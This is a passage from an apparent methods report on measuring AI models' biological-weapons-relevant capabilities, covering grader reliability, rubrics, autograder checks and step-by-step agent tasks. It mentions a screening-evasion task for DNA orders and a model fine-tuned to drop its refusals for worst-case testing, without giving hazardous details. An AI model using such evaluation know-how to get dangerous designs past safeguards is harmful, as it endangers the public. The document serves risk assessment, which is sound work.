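| 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 94 | 376 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 78 | 624 |
| Error-free grading | 1.00 | 0.50 | 63 | – |

Whether to recruit more graders or more participants depends on how much work it takes to produce a response and how much it takes to grade one. A RAND plan could take up to 240 hours of work, so it made sense to have eight people read it. OpenAI collected about 500 short answers, and a grader who spent 15 minutes on each would need 125 hours to grade them all.

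One of Anthropic's tests consisted of 33 questions about biological weapons. External experts graded the answers by hand, comparing them with answers that human specialists had written earlier. The threshold was to match or beat the specialists on 27 questions. Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17, and Anthropic acknowledged that the test had "low scoring reliability due to human grading".

Tossing a coin would give a score of about 17 out of 33. The model may have been about as good as the specialists, or the grading may have been so noisy that the comparison meant little. Noise also makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a model gives the better answer on 30 of the 33 questions, but the graders pick the better answer only 70% of the time. They would credit the model with about 22 questions (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 3), well short of the threshold of 27. Anthropic took the score of 17 as evidence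 that the model was below the threshold, but poor grading alone could produce a similar score for a model well above it.

Reliability can fall even if the graders are just as accurate, because it also depends on how much the plans differ in quality. If the grading error has a variance of 1 and the quality of the plans has a variance of 4, the reliability is 0.8. If all the plans come from strong models and their quality has a variance of only 1, the reliability with the same graders is 0.5. A reliability figure from a study of novices may therefore be too high for a comparison of two advanced systems.

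Even when reliability is high, two graders can rank every plan in the same order while one always gives 2 points more, which matters if the threshold is a fixed score. They can also agree because they make the same mistake. To measure reliability, researchers need the scores from before any discussion, because afterwards the graders have adopted each other's reasons.

Agreement between studies is also weaker confirmation when their graders have similar backgrounds. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) compared four early studies of whether language models help people plan an attack, and found that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had taken part in three. Two of RAND's eight graders were affiliated with Gryphon, which also wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks. Deloitte, which graded the Claude Opus 4 trial, had bought Gryphon the year before. The field is small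 and may have few other qualified graders.

### The grading ceiling

Grading error of this kind averages out across graders. The grading ceiling is a harder problem, because adding graders of the same ability doesn't raise it. For a choice between "works" and "doesn't work", the ceiling is the point where a grader's chance of being right falls to 50%.

Below that level, a panel improves on its members, just as a vote among experts can improve an answer key. If three independent graders are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

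p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three graders judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. At 50%, the majority is no better than one grader, and at 40% it is right only 35% of the time. Graders can do worse than chance when a correct design breaks a rule they learned from older work, or when a flawed one resembles something that has worked before. As with answer keys, a panel gains nothing if its members all make the same mistakes.

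A panel's limited accuracy can hide a model's progress. Suppose a model produces 100 designs, of which 30 work, and the panel judges each design correctly 70% of the time. The panel passes 21 designs that work and 21 that don't, or 42 in total. A better model then produces 60 working designs out of 100, but its designs are less familiar and the panel is right only half the time. The number of working designs has doubled, but the number passed has risen only from 42 to 50. A panel that is right half the time would pass about 50 designs however many of them worked.

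Agreement among graders doesn't show the limits of what they can judge. They may disagree about a design that is too advanced for them, but they may also all reject it for the same bad reason. SecureBio's experts knew they had reached their limit when they couldn't say whether one of GPT-6 Astra's approaches would work, but if they had confidently misjudged it, their verdict would have looked like an ordinary grade.

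An expert baseline gives a hint of how competent the graders are. The virologists who took SecureBio's test averaged 22.1%, which is a good reason to test how well similar people would judge a model's free answers to the same problems. But the baseline doesn't measure how well they grade, because answering and checking are different skills. A scientist may recognise a good solution that she wouldn't have thought of. In other cases checking is no easier than answering. A doctor who doesn't know which of two drugs works better learns little from a colleague's confident recommendation, because only a trial would settle the question.

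The most direct way to test expert judges is to give them answers that experiments have already shown to be right or wrong, and count how often they judge correctly. The answers should range in difficulty so that the assessor can see where accuracy approaches 50%. This works only up to the hardest problem with a known result, and the designs that cause the most concern may be harder.

Attackers are also limited by how well they can judge a model's answers. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms. The model averaged 0.45, but counting only its best answer from 30 attempts at each question raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic treated the average as the better estimate because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were correct. This reasoning is fair for novices, but a specialist with a laboratory could test several answers and keep the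 one that worked, so the higher score may be closer to the truth for specialists.

### Where the usual remedies stop working

Assessors can judge more advanced plans by giving each part to someone who specialises in it. A protein chemist will notice mistakes that a general biologist would miss. But each specialist may approve a part that doesn't fit with the others. Graders who discuss the plan, as RAND's did, could catch some of these mismatches, which a formula that combines separate scores can't reveal. Panels also need enough specialists, which is a serious constraint if only three people are available to assess chemical weapons, and there may be no specialist at all for a truly new idea.

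More time and better references also help, because an expert who has a week and a good library can check each claim and repeat the calculations. She may then grade well above the level at which she could answer unaided. This doesn't work when the plan depends on something that nobody has published or measured. It is also slow, while a model can write a new plan in minutes. The reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 warn that time-intensive expert grading may become impractical as models improve.

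Many people find it easier to say which of two plans is better than to give either one a score. Such paired comparisons cancel out differences in strictness, because a harsh grader is harsh to both plans. A common model converts the choices into quality scores a and b, so that the chance of preferring the first plan is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A gap of 1 in score corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring plan. Comparing every pair of RAND's 15 plans would take 105 comparisons, although assessors can usually manage with fewer. The method suits testing whether a new model is better than an older one already judged safe. It can't show whether either plan would work, since one hopeless plan can be better than another. Above the ceiling, assessors' choices become random or start to depend on something else, such as how fluent the writing is.

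The last remedy relies on the fact that a single mistake can make a plan fail. A grader who finds one fatal flaw can reject a plan even if she doesn't understand most of it. The number of critical failures in Anthropic's trials is therefore informative even without a precise overall score. However, an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol doesn't rule out a few protocols with none. If failures occurred independently at that rate, about 1 protocol in 74 would have none, and the proportion could be higher if failures cluster in the weakest protocols.

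Searching for flaws works best on plans that have many of them. If a grader has a 50% chance of noticing each fatal flaw, she will miss all the flaws in a plan with four about 6% of the time, but she will miss a single flaw half the time. So a grader who finds nothing may have overlooked the plan's only flaw. Finding a flaw that looks fatal on paper also doesn't prove that the plan's author would fail, because someone who sees a step fail may work out why and try again.

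## Rubrics and reference answers for open responses

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. An expert writes it before anyone has written an answer, so she doesn't have to decide while grading which parts of a plan matter and how much. A person or language model that knows much less than she does can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers, because checking whether a plan contains a named step is easier than working out which steps it needs.

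Rubrics make it practical to test models regularly on questions that need long answers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that short question sets don't test the reasoning and planning a model would need to guide someone through a complex experiment. Long answers test more of these skills, and a tester with a rubric can grade them for every new model without reconvening an expert panel.

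### Writing the criteria

Suppose a tester wants a plan for baking a birthday cake for thirty children, one of whom has a nut allergy. The tester first asks three bakers for model answers, because a single baker might treat her own habits as requirements. Anything a good plan must include becomes a criterion. Each criterion covers one point that a grader can mark yes or no, so "lets the cake cool before icing it" is better than "good timing". OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes rubrics that similarly divide the expected response to a life science research task into specific scientific claims, calculations and decisions.

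The table shows a finished rubric and the marks for two plans. The fluent plan is two pages long, includes a timetable and a shopping list, and calls for covering the cake in marzipan. The terse plan is six lines long.

| Criterion | Points | Fluent plan | Terse plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales the recipe to thirty portions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives an oven temperature and time for the larger tin | 2 | 2 | 0 |
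| Lets the cake cool before icing it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses no ingredient that contains nuts (essential) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains how to carry the cake to the party | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 7 |

Both plans get 7 out of 10, but the fluent one uses marzipan, which contains almonds and could put a child with a nut allergy in hospital. The terse one only leaves out the oven setting, which the baker can look up in a cookbook.

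Giving the essential criterion more points helps only up to a point. If the pass mark is 60%, a plan that misses one essential criterion fails only if that criterion carries more than 40% of the points. Two such criteria would take up more than 80% of the total, and three can't fit. The alternative is a gate:

Score = G × (points earned / points available)

where G is 1 if the plan meets every essential criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The fluent plan now scores 0 and the terse one still scores 70%. However, a gate makes grading mistakes more costly. If a rubric has five essential criteria and a grader judges each correctly 95% of the time, a perfect plan has a 23% chance of scoring zero (1 − 0.95⁵).

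Trying the rubric on sample answers shows where the wording fails. An early draft might have said "takes account of the nut allergy". The fluent plan reminds the baker to ask parents about allergies, so some graders would have given it the points. The revised wording prevents that, but a grader who doesn't bake may still not know what marzipan contains, so the expert writing the rubric adds a note that it counts as nuts. Such notes pass her knowledge on to the grader, but she can write them only for mistakes she thinks of or sees in the samples.

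Rubrics also often mishandle the order of steps. A plan to ice the cake and then leave it to cool contains both steps, so a criterion that checks only whether they are present would give it full marks. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques, and listed clarity and the sequence of steps among the difficulties in designing their rubrics.

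*HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice about privacy, safety and security, shows how rubrics can be tested and revised when a model does the grading. The researcher who drafted each rubric applied it to one randomly chosen response, and a second researcher checked the result until the two agreed. The team then had a model apply the rubrics and briefly explain why it marked each criterion as met or unmet. When the model and the team disagreed about how an answer was delivered, the team reworded the criterion. It stopped when further changes no longer improved the correlation between the model's scores and human scores.

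Revising a rubric against a set of answers is a sensible way to find ambiguous wording, but it can make agreement look better than it is. After enough rewording, the rubric may fit the quirks of those answers. A fair test measures agreement on answers that the team did not use in the revision.

### Long-form biological-risk questions

OpenAI wrote its long-form questions and rubrics with Gryphon Scientific because of the firm's experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. The questions cover all five stages of creating a biological threat and test whether a model can supply sensitive information such as protocols, tacit knowledge and accurate plans. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports a human expert baseline of about 20%.

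In 2025, OpenAI used the test on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a version to comply with dangerous requests and search the web, as a determined attacker might, and this version scored higher than the experts. It still fell short of the expert baseline at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it on that task too.

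One explanation is that the model had wide knowledge but poor troubleshooting skills. Another is that the rubrics reward thoroughness. If a rubric lists twenty points and an expert writes down only the four she considers decisive, she scores 20%, while a model that writes three pages covers many of the others. Both explanations could be true, and the scores can't separate them. It would help to ask specialists which of the points the experts left out would have changed the outcome.

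### World-class Biology

The 70 questions in SecureBio's World-class Biology test often require rare knowledge, a deep understanding of a narrow topic, or the ability to predict a result or an interaction.

Rubrics allow partial credit, which gets more information out of a small number of questions. If each question is scored right or wrong and half the answers are right, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error over 70 questions is 0.5/√70, or 6 percentage points. If partial credit reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, the standard error is 3.6 points. Right-or-wrong scoring would need about 194 questions to match that.

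Rubrics for difficult questions are harder to check because few people can tell whether a rubric has left out a good answer.

### TroubleshootingBench

TroubleshootingBench needs only a short *reference answer* for each question, because its authors introduced the error themselves. Scientists submitted more than 100 private protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after experts checked their quality. Each protocol has three questions. GPT-6 Astra's plain score of 48.44% was already above the 36.4% threshold, so the treatment of refusals doesn't affect the result.

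The twelve scientists whose answers set the threshold answered only one question per protocol, or 52 in all. In 2025 OpenAI tested its models on the same 52, so the comparison was fair. OpenAI says in its account of Astra that the test has 156 questions, but it keeps the same threshold. If Astra took the full set, some of its 12-point lead could come from a difference in difficulty between the extra 104 questions and the 52 that the scientists answered.

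The number of questions also affects the margin of error. The standard error of Astra's plain score is 6.9 points with 52 questions and 4.0 with 156, but the second figure is too low. Three questions about one protocol are partly a test of the same knowledge, so they count for fewer than three independent ones. If the results on questions about the same protocol have a correlation of r, the effective number of questions is

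156 / (1 + 2r)

With r = 0.3 this is about 98, and the standard error is 5 points. Astra's lead is then 2.4 standard errors, but this doesn't account for uncertainty in the 80th percentile, which for twelve people depends on the scores of two or three of them. So Astra probably does better than most of these scientists would, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

A reference answer can also be too narrow. A cake can sink because of old baking powder, a cool oven or a door opened too early, and a question about a sunken cake may not give enough detail to identify the cause. If the reference answer is the oven door, a baker who blames the baking powder scores zero. Four-fifths of the scientists scored no more than about 36%, which could mean that the errors are subtle or that the reference answers exclude other reasonable diagnoses. To find out, a tester could ask new specialists who haven't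 seen the key how many of the rejected answers are plausible.

### Checking the automated grader

Testers now often use a language model, or *autograder*, to apply the rubric. The checks described here test only whether the autograder applies the rubric as written, not whether the rubric is any good. An autograder would therefore pass them if it correctly followed a rubric under which the marzipan cake earns 7 points.

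McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state, at a minimum, whether they validated an autograder against human experts, against another autograder or not at all. Developers who used experts should give their number and qualifications, and those who did either kind of check should report the level of agreement. A shortened or redacted rubric is enough, so developers don't have to publish hazardous details.

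OpenAI's check of its long-form test falls short of this standard. OpenAI (2025) used o1-preview as the autograder, compared its grades with those of one trusted biosecurity expert, and revised both the rubric and the autograder after the expert's feedback. It doesn't give a figure for agreement. Even perfect agreement with one expert wouldn't show that another expert would read the criteria the same way.

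RAND has published more. In 2025 Persaud and colleagues reported that their autograder reached parity with human experts, but called the finding preliminary and asked for a more rigorous study. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, returned to the same benchmark. They used 48 biology answers that three doctoral-level experts had already graded, with between 1 and 22 criteria per question, and treated the average of the three expert scores as correct. They measured the mean absolute error as a share of the scale:

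Error = (1/N) × Σ |autograder score − expert score| / (length of scale)

An error of 0.12 means the autograder was off by 1.2 points on average on a ten-point scale. The table compares giving the autograder the whole rubric at once with asking it about each criterion separately.

| Grader | Whole rubric at once | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
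| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| Three people without expertise | 0.187 | – |

Separating the criteria seems to help smaller models, which may miss items in a long list, but not larger ones. Most of the differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues also tried optimising the prompt automatically and having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, but neither helped consistently.

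The non-experts were research assistants with at most an introductory college course in biology. When Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage over the non-experts shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much, which is a good reason to prefer it to untrained people, but this comparison isn't evidence that an autograder can replace the experts.

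How much an error of 0.12 matters depends on whether the errors consistently go in the same direction. If they go both ways at random, they mostly cancel, and the average score over 48 answers would be off by about 2 points. If the autograder is always too generous, the average would be off by the full 12 points, which could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

A more serious limitation is that all 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. An autograder that detects when a weak answer misses a criterion may do worse with a strong answer that meets the criterion in unfamiliar words or includes a persuasive argument for a mistaken claim. Testers need to repeat the check with answers from the kind of model they are assessing.

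Lee and colleagues gave their autograders a harder test. They used them to determine whether AI agents had taken certain steps while using biological software, such as checking that the output met the task's requirements. Each criterion was a yes-or-no question decided by a majority vote of three models. These verdicts supplemented the main scores, which came from fixed rules. For every criterion, the researchers edited one transcript so that it should pass and another so that it should fail, and a biologist reviewed the results. This gave four sets of 16 or 18 transcripts on which random guessing would be right half the time.

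In a repeated test, the chosen panels of models were right on 88.9%, 66.7%, 68.8% and 62.5% of the transcripts. The lowest figure is 10 out of 16, and tossing a coin for each transcript would do at least that well 23% of the time. Lee and colleagues had also picked the panels for their accuracy on the same transcripts. The 14 candidate models can form up to 364 panels of three, so some will do well by luck, and accuracy on new transcripts may be lower still.

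These figures look much worse than those of Dev and colleagues, but the tasks were different. The transcripts were deliberately close to the line between pass and fail, whereas ordinary answers include many easy cases. The comparison still suggests that an autograder can get the average score roughly right while often being wrong about individual criteria, which would be a problem for any rubric with a gate.

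Agreement between the models was a poor guide to their accuracy. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. The panel with the highest alpha, 0.61, had the lowest accuracy, and the panel with an alpha of 0.08 was right slightly more often. One model gave the same verdicts in all ten runs but was wrong on 37.5% of the transcripts. Taking the median of several autograder runs, as in an example from McCaslin and colleagues, therefore removes random errors but not consistent ones.

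*LabCompiler* (2026), a paper on turning imperfect laboratory protocols into steps that people and machines can carry out, uses a better design for checking an autograder against experts. Two experts graded each sampled response blind and independently, using the same rubric as the model. The autograder's agreement with each expert can therefore be compared with the experts' agreement with each other. If the experts agree on 80% of the criteria, an autograder that agrees with each of them on 78% is applying the rubric about as well as another expert would. If the experts agreed on 98%, the same 78% would be disappointing.

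### Checklists and global ratings in medicine

Medical schools have faced the same choice for decades. In many clinical examinations, candidates move between stations, where they interview an actor playing a patient or perform a procedure. The examiner can tick off items on a checklist, such as "asks about sleep", or give a global rating of the whole performance.

Checklists don't always give better results than global ratings, even though they seem more objective. In *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales*, Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) used both methods in an examination of surgical trainees. Experts' global ratings were more consistent across exam stations than checklist scores and distinguished better between levels of training. Adding a checklist to the global ratings didn't improve them.

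In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors, all of whom interviewed actors playing patients. The experienced doctors got the highest global ratings but the lowest checklist scores.

Experts can lose points on a checklist because they don't need every step. A medical student who isn't sure what is wrong with a patient asks all twenty standard questions and scores twenty points. An experienced doctor may recognise the likely illness after three answers, ask five more questions to rule out the alternatives, and score only eight.

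The results of Hodges and colleagues fit this explanation but don't prove that the experienced doctors did better work. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they reached the right diagnosis. Examiners may have rated the experienced doctors higher partly because those doctors looked confident. This is a known weakness of global ratings, and it would also favour a fluent language model.

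A later review found the case against checklists weaker than earlier work had suggested. *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists Versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies that used both methods. Examiners agreed with each other about equally well with either method. Global ratings were more consistent across stations and may better capture the finer points of expertise.

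For AI systems, the bias can go either way. Current models tend to write down everything that might be relevant, so a checklist probably scores them too high compared with busy human experts. A system that is better than the people who wrote the rubric might score too low, because it could leave out steps it doesn't need.

A tester can partly fix this by telling the system to state every step, including obvious ones it would otherwise take without mentioning. That doesn't help when the system has found a method that makes a step unnecessary, because an honest answer will still leave the step out and lose the points.

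A global rating can't simply replace the checklist, because it depends on the grader's own skill. A senior doctor can recognise skill in a colleague because she has it herself, but a grader who is less capable than the system may mistake a brilliant shortcut for an oversight. It is more useful to collect both scores for a sample of answers and examine those where they disagree. A high rating with a low checklist score may mean the rubric left out a good method, while a low rating with a high checklist score may mean it left out an essential criterion.

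### Correct answers that nobody foresaw

The rubric is limited by what its writers could anticipate. Suppose a system responds to the birthday cake task by ordering a cake from a bakery that doesn't allow nuts on the premises. The child is safe and the party has a cake, but the plan misses the points for scaling a recipe, setting an oven and cooling the cake. It gets the points for avoiding nuts and perhaps one for transport, for a total of 4 out of 10.

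A better system can therefore get a lower score, and a tester could mistake the improvement for a decline in ability. For example, an older system might solve 60 out of 100 problems, all by methods in the rubrics, while a newer one solves 80 but uses unforeseen methods for 30 of them. If those 30 get no credit, the newer system scores 50 and the older one 60.

Collecting more reference answers covers more of the good methods, though slowly. If one good answer in ten uses a particular method, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of ten reference answers will include it, and a 4% chance that none of thirty will. A method that no expert has thought of won't appear however many experts contribute.

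Quality control can even lower the highest level of skill a test can measure. LifeSciBench accepts a task only if it has a verifiable correct answer or at least 90% of reviewers in the field agree. This rule usefully excludes ambiguous questions, but when an answer can't be verified, it also excludes questions that one expert gets right and most others still get wrong.

In RAND's free-response test of software choice, a model could get credit for a suitable program that the question writers hadn't thought of. Lee and colleagues reviewed the literature before accepting a program that wasn't in the answer key.

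The first drawback is the time needed to review unlisted answers. The test produced 1,281 free responses. If one in ten named an unlisted program and each took half an hour to look up, the reviews would take about 64 hours, though repeated answers would reduce that. Software is also an easy case, since a program's documentation describes what it does. Checking an unlisted step in a long plan could take a specialist days.

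Accepting new answers also makes it harder to compare models. If reviewers accept a new answer in June, they have to regrade every model they tested in May, or later models will have an easier test. They also need to review some of the answers already on the list, as in an audit of an answer key, because if they only add answers, their corrections can only raise scores.

Reviewing unlisted answers also brings back the expert judgement that the rubric was supposed to avoid. A reviewer can use the literature to confirm that an unlisted answer is correct if someone has published the evidence. If there is no published evidence on a new design, she has to rely on her own opinion, and her grading has the same limits as any other expert's.

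Authors can avoid some of these reviews by writing criteria about results instead of methods. The bakery order would meet the criterion "The children get a cake without nuts, on time" but fail one about oven temperature. Unless a program can check the result, though, the grader has to work out whether an unfamiliar plan would achieve it, which takes more expertise than looking for a named step.

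## Dividing a long task into steps that can be checked

A program can often check one step of a long task even if only an expert could judge the whole plan. Suppose an AI agent (a language model that uses software and works through many steps by itself) has to make a bookcase for an alcove. Anyone who marks its written plan needs to know some carpentry. But along the way the agent writes a cutting list, an order for timber and a file of instructions for a cutting machine, and a program can test all three.

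The tester starts by listing the steps from the first decision to the finished bookcase. She then picks the steps that produce an artefact, such as a file, a number or a sequence, and writes an automated check for each. The checks might add up the pieces on the cutting list to see whether they give the right height and width, and confirm that the timber yard sells long enough boards. They might also run the machine's instructions in a simulator and compare the cuts with the list. Finally, the tester combines the results into an estimate of *end-to-end success*, which means completing the whole task.

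These checks don't need an answer key. The tester only has to know what conditions a good result must meet, which is often much easier than knowing how to produce one. Thousands of different cutting lists would make a sound bookcase, and the program accepts all of them, including some that no carpenter would have thought of. A reader with a list of expected steps might mark down the unexpected ones.

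### Three tasks from a longer chain

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles for tests of this kind in biology. The tests should measure skills that could contribute to serious harm, without revealing hazardous information. They should let the model use tools, cover varied abilities and, ideally, follow successive steps of a single path to harm. Scoring should be objective and fast enough to repeat on many models, and the human baseline should be precisely specified.

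Liu and colleagues prefer to score with a program that checks what the agent has produced. Their second choice is a language model validated as a grader. They reserve human scoring for "the worst case", and then only with a clear rubric.

Liu and colleagues built three tasks, which SecureBio has used to test new models. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a given longer sequence. Screening Evasion tests whether the agent can get a design past the checks that suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. The researchers withheld the prompt for this task. In the third task, the agent writes code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA by a standard method. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, full marks on the robot task require the right volumes, equipment, transfers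 and incubation.

The table gives the experts' average and the results of two of the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages leave out refused attempts.

| Task | Experts | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.00 (refused 58%) |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 | 0.78 | Refused all |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Every model beat the median expert on the tasks it attempted. The models did worst on Screening Evasion, which has no published method. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models apply established techniques well but are weaker at inventing new ones.

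The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks. Between 9 and 13 biologists attempted each task, with a limit of five hours. They had to write Python code, and some lost marks through coding errors. A biologist who needed DNA fragments would normally use a design program or work by hand. However, the biologists' instructions contained more hints than the models', and the graders corrected their simple syntax errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer baseline would let people use their usual tools.

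The scores also aren't success rates, because each task gives partial credit across several criteria. A script that sets up the robot correctly and then transfers the wrong volume still earns points, even though it would ruin the experiment. Opus 4.6's score of 0.90 on the robot task has a standard error of 0.03 over ten runs. If each run produced one script, and nine scored 1 and one scored 0, the standard error would be about 0.10. The reported error is smaller, so several scripts must have fallen a little short. Five flawless scripts and five that met 80% of the criteria would fit the figures, and the model would then have fully succeeded only half the time.

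Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, an older model. A human assistant gave it the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot's deck, and told it where the materials were. The model's code often contained errors at first, mostly in the exact names of equipment. The assistant passed the error messages back, and the model fixed each problem in one round. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the right DNA.

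Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Still, the model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it didn't always check its code in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it received every error message until the code ran. The score for a single step can therefore depend a good deal on whether the system receives feedback on its mistakes.

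### Every check passed, and the question still open

In RAND's work on biological software, besides asking which program suits a job, Lee and colleagues had agents operate two programs on deliberately simple tasks. The programs were EVEscape, which predicts how viral proteins might evade the immune system, and ESM3, which designs proteins. The agents had to navigate each program's code, work out what information it needed and run it.

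When a step asks the agent to make a prediction with software, a tester can check the answer against a known result. The tester runs the program correctly on the same input and accepts any number within a small tolerance of the output. A match is good evidence that the agent operated the software properly, but only an experiment can show whether the prediction is true of a real virus.

Designing a new protein has no single correct answer. One task started from green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein that glows. Lee and colleagues scored designs on the similarity of their sequences and structures, and on how many of the protein's critical positions they kept. An agent could pass every check by finding the right file, running ESM3 without errors and producing a valid sequence with a plausible structure and every critical position intact. Someone would still have to make the protein and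 shine a light on it to learn whether it glows.

The step checks were still informative. Agents could operate both programs, but most couldn't do so every time, and their reliability varied with the protein. Many failures came from mishandled data or from mistakes in working without supervision. Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail the instructions contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. The extra detail didn't reliably help, and on one viral protein many models seemed to do worse with more of it, probably because it had nothing to do with the mistakes they were making. A single pass or fail for the whole task would have hidden this. (Some models also refused many of the tasks that involved viral proteins.)

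The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a harmless project that had both kinds of check. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins without living cells. A program checked that each design was scientifically sound and that the laboratory's robots could carry it out, and the robots then made the mixtures and measured the results. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of a standard test protein fell to $422 per gram, compared with $698 in earlier work by another group. Every design that reached the robots had passed the program's check, so a tester who scored GPT-5 only on whether its designs were valid would have given the best mixture and a useless one the same mark.

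### From step scores to end-to-end success

Averaging the step scores gives the wrong answer for a chain in which every step is necessary. Say the bookcase takes five steps, and the agent completes four of them 90% of the time but manages the machine instructions only 30% of the time. The average is 78%. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the probabilities multiply:

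End-to-end success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

That gives 0.9⁴ × 0.3, or about 20%, so the agent produces a bookcase about one time in five, although its average score across the five steps is 78%. Raising the weak step to 90% would increase end-to-end success to 59%, while perfecting the other four would increase it only to 30%.

Real work usually allows more than one attempt. If the agent notices every failure and can try each step up to three times, with a fresh chance each time, a step with success rate p succeeds with probability

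1 − (1 − p)³

The four good steps become almost certain to succeed and the weak one's success rate rises to 66%, so end-to-end success is about 65%. The same five scores can therefore lead to very different results, depending on how the work is organised.

| Assumption | End-to-end success |
|---|---|
| One attempt per step, steps independent | 20% |
| Up to three attempts per step, every failure noticed | 65% |
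| Up to three attempts per step, half of failures noticed | 36% |
| One attempt, and the agent never fails another step when the hard one succeeds | 30% |
| One attempt, and a later step repairs half of the failures at the hard one | 43% |
| One attempt, and a shop sells the panels ready-cut | 66% |

The third row matters because many failures are not apparent right away. A robot's software reports a misspelled name at once, which is why o4-mini-high could recover so easily, but a panel that is 2 centimetres too short can go unnoticed until someone assembles the bookcase. An agent that overlooks half of its mistakes benefits much less from being allowed to repeat a step.

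It is also a strong assumption that each attempt has a fresh chance of success. A success rate of 30% could mean that the agent has a 30% chance with any alcove, or that it always succeeds with three alcoves in ten and never with the other seven. In the second case, repeated attempts don't help with the hard step, and end-to-end success stays at about 30%. To tell the two apart, a tester has to run the same problem several times and see whether the results vary.

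Correlation between steps has a similar effect. An oddly shaped alcove makes every step harder, so failures tend to fall on the same attempts, and the whole job succeeds more often than the product of the steps' success rates suggests. It can't succeed more often than its weakest step, so the maximum here is 30% if each step gets one attempt. If the failures instead fell on different attempts, the job might never succeed, because the failure rates add up to 110%. Without an assumption about correlation, the five scores therefore show only that the whole job's success rate is between 0 and 30%. The gap between the product and the maximum widens with longer chains. Ten steps at 90% each give 35% if they are independent and 90% if the same attempts fail every time.

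The last two rows of the table involve changes to the chain of steps. A failed check at one step needn't end the task, since a carpenter can plane down a panel that came out too long. And if a shop sells ready-cut panels, the agent can skip the hard step. One team in RAND's 2024 red-team study did something similar by choosing a route that avoided the hardest science. A low score on a bottleneck step is therefore reassuring only if there is no easy way around that step.

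Multiplying the three ABC-Bench scores would be a mistake because they include partial credit and the two design tasks are partly alternatives, since either could supply the pieces that the robot joins. Also, a model that refused every attempt at Screening Evasion has no score for that task. Liu and colleagues hope that tests like theirs will eventually support an estimate for a whole path, but they note that the current three don't cover every step. SecureBio calls them "a slice of the risk pathway".

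### What the division leaves out

Dividing a task into steps gives the system a plan that it would otherwise have to make itself. The robot task in ABC-Bench names the method, lists the equipment and states what each container holds. When agents looked for the kit's instruction manual and couldn't download it, Liu and colleagues put a copy in the agents' working environment. This was fair because the experts could read the manual online. But an agent that can follow these instructions may still be unable to decide which method to use, or to realise that it needs a manual.

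Reilly and colleagues had agents search the laboratory records, with instructions that did not point them to the important evidence. The agents often showed what they knew only after a hint. A test that divides the work in advance gives such a hint at every step.

How serious this defect is depends on the user. An expert may already have a plan and want help only with carrying it out, so step scores measure fairly directly how much the system helps her. A novice has no plan, so he may not know which steps to ask about. If he doesn't, the scores will overstate how much the system helps him, even if he gets high-quality help with every step he does ask about.

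Dividing a task into steps also leaves untested how the steps fit together. Suppose the cutting list calls for five shelves of 400 millimetres from a 2-metre board. The lengths add up, and the machine follows the list exactly. But each cut turns 3 millimetres of wood into sawdust, so the last shelf comes out at 388 millimetres. Separate checks of the list and the machine could both be done properly and still miss this error.

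In ABC-Bench, the robot task starts with pieces of DNA that the tester supplies at stated concentrations, so the agent doesn't have to work with pieces it designed itself. A tester who multiplies scores from clean starting points like this may be using the wrong probabilities. Each step's probability should be the chance of completing it given what the earlier steps actually produced. If an agent completes each of two steps 90% of the time from clean inputs, the product is 81%. If it completes the second only 60% of the time when it starts from its own work, the true figure is 54%. The product can also be too low, because an agent that made the earlier choices may have more information about them than a brief description would convey.

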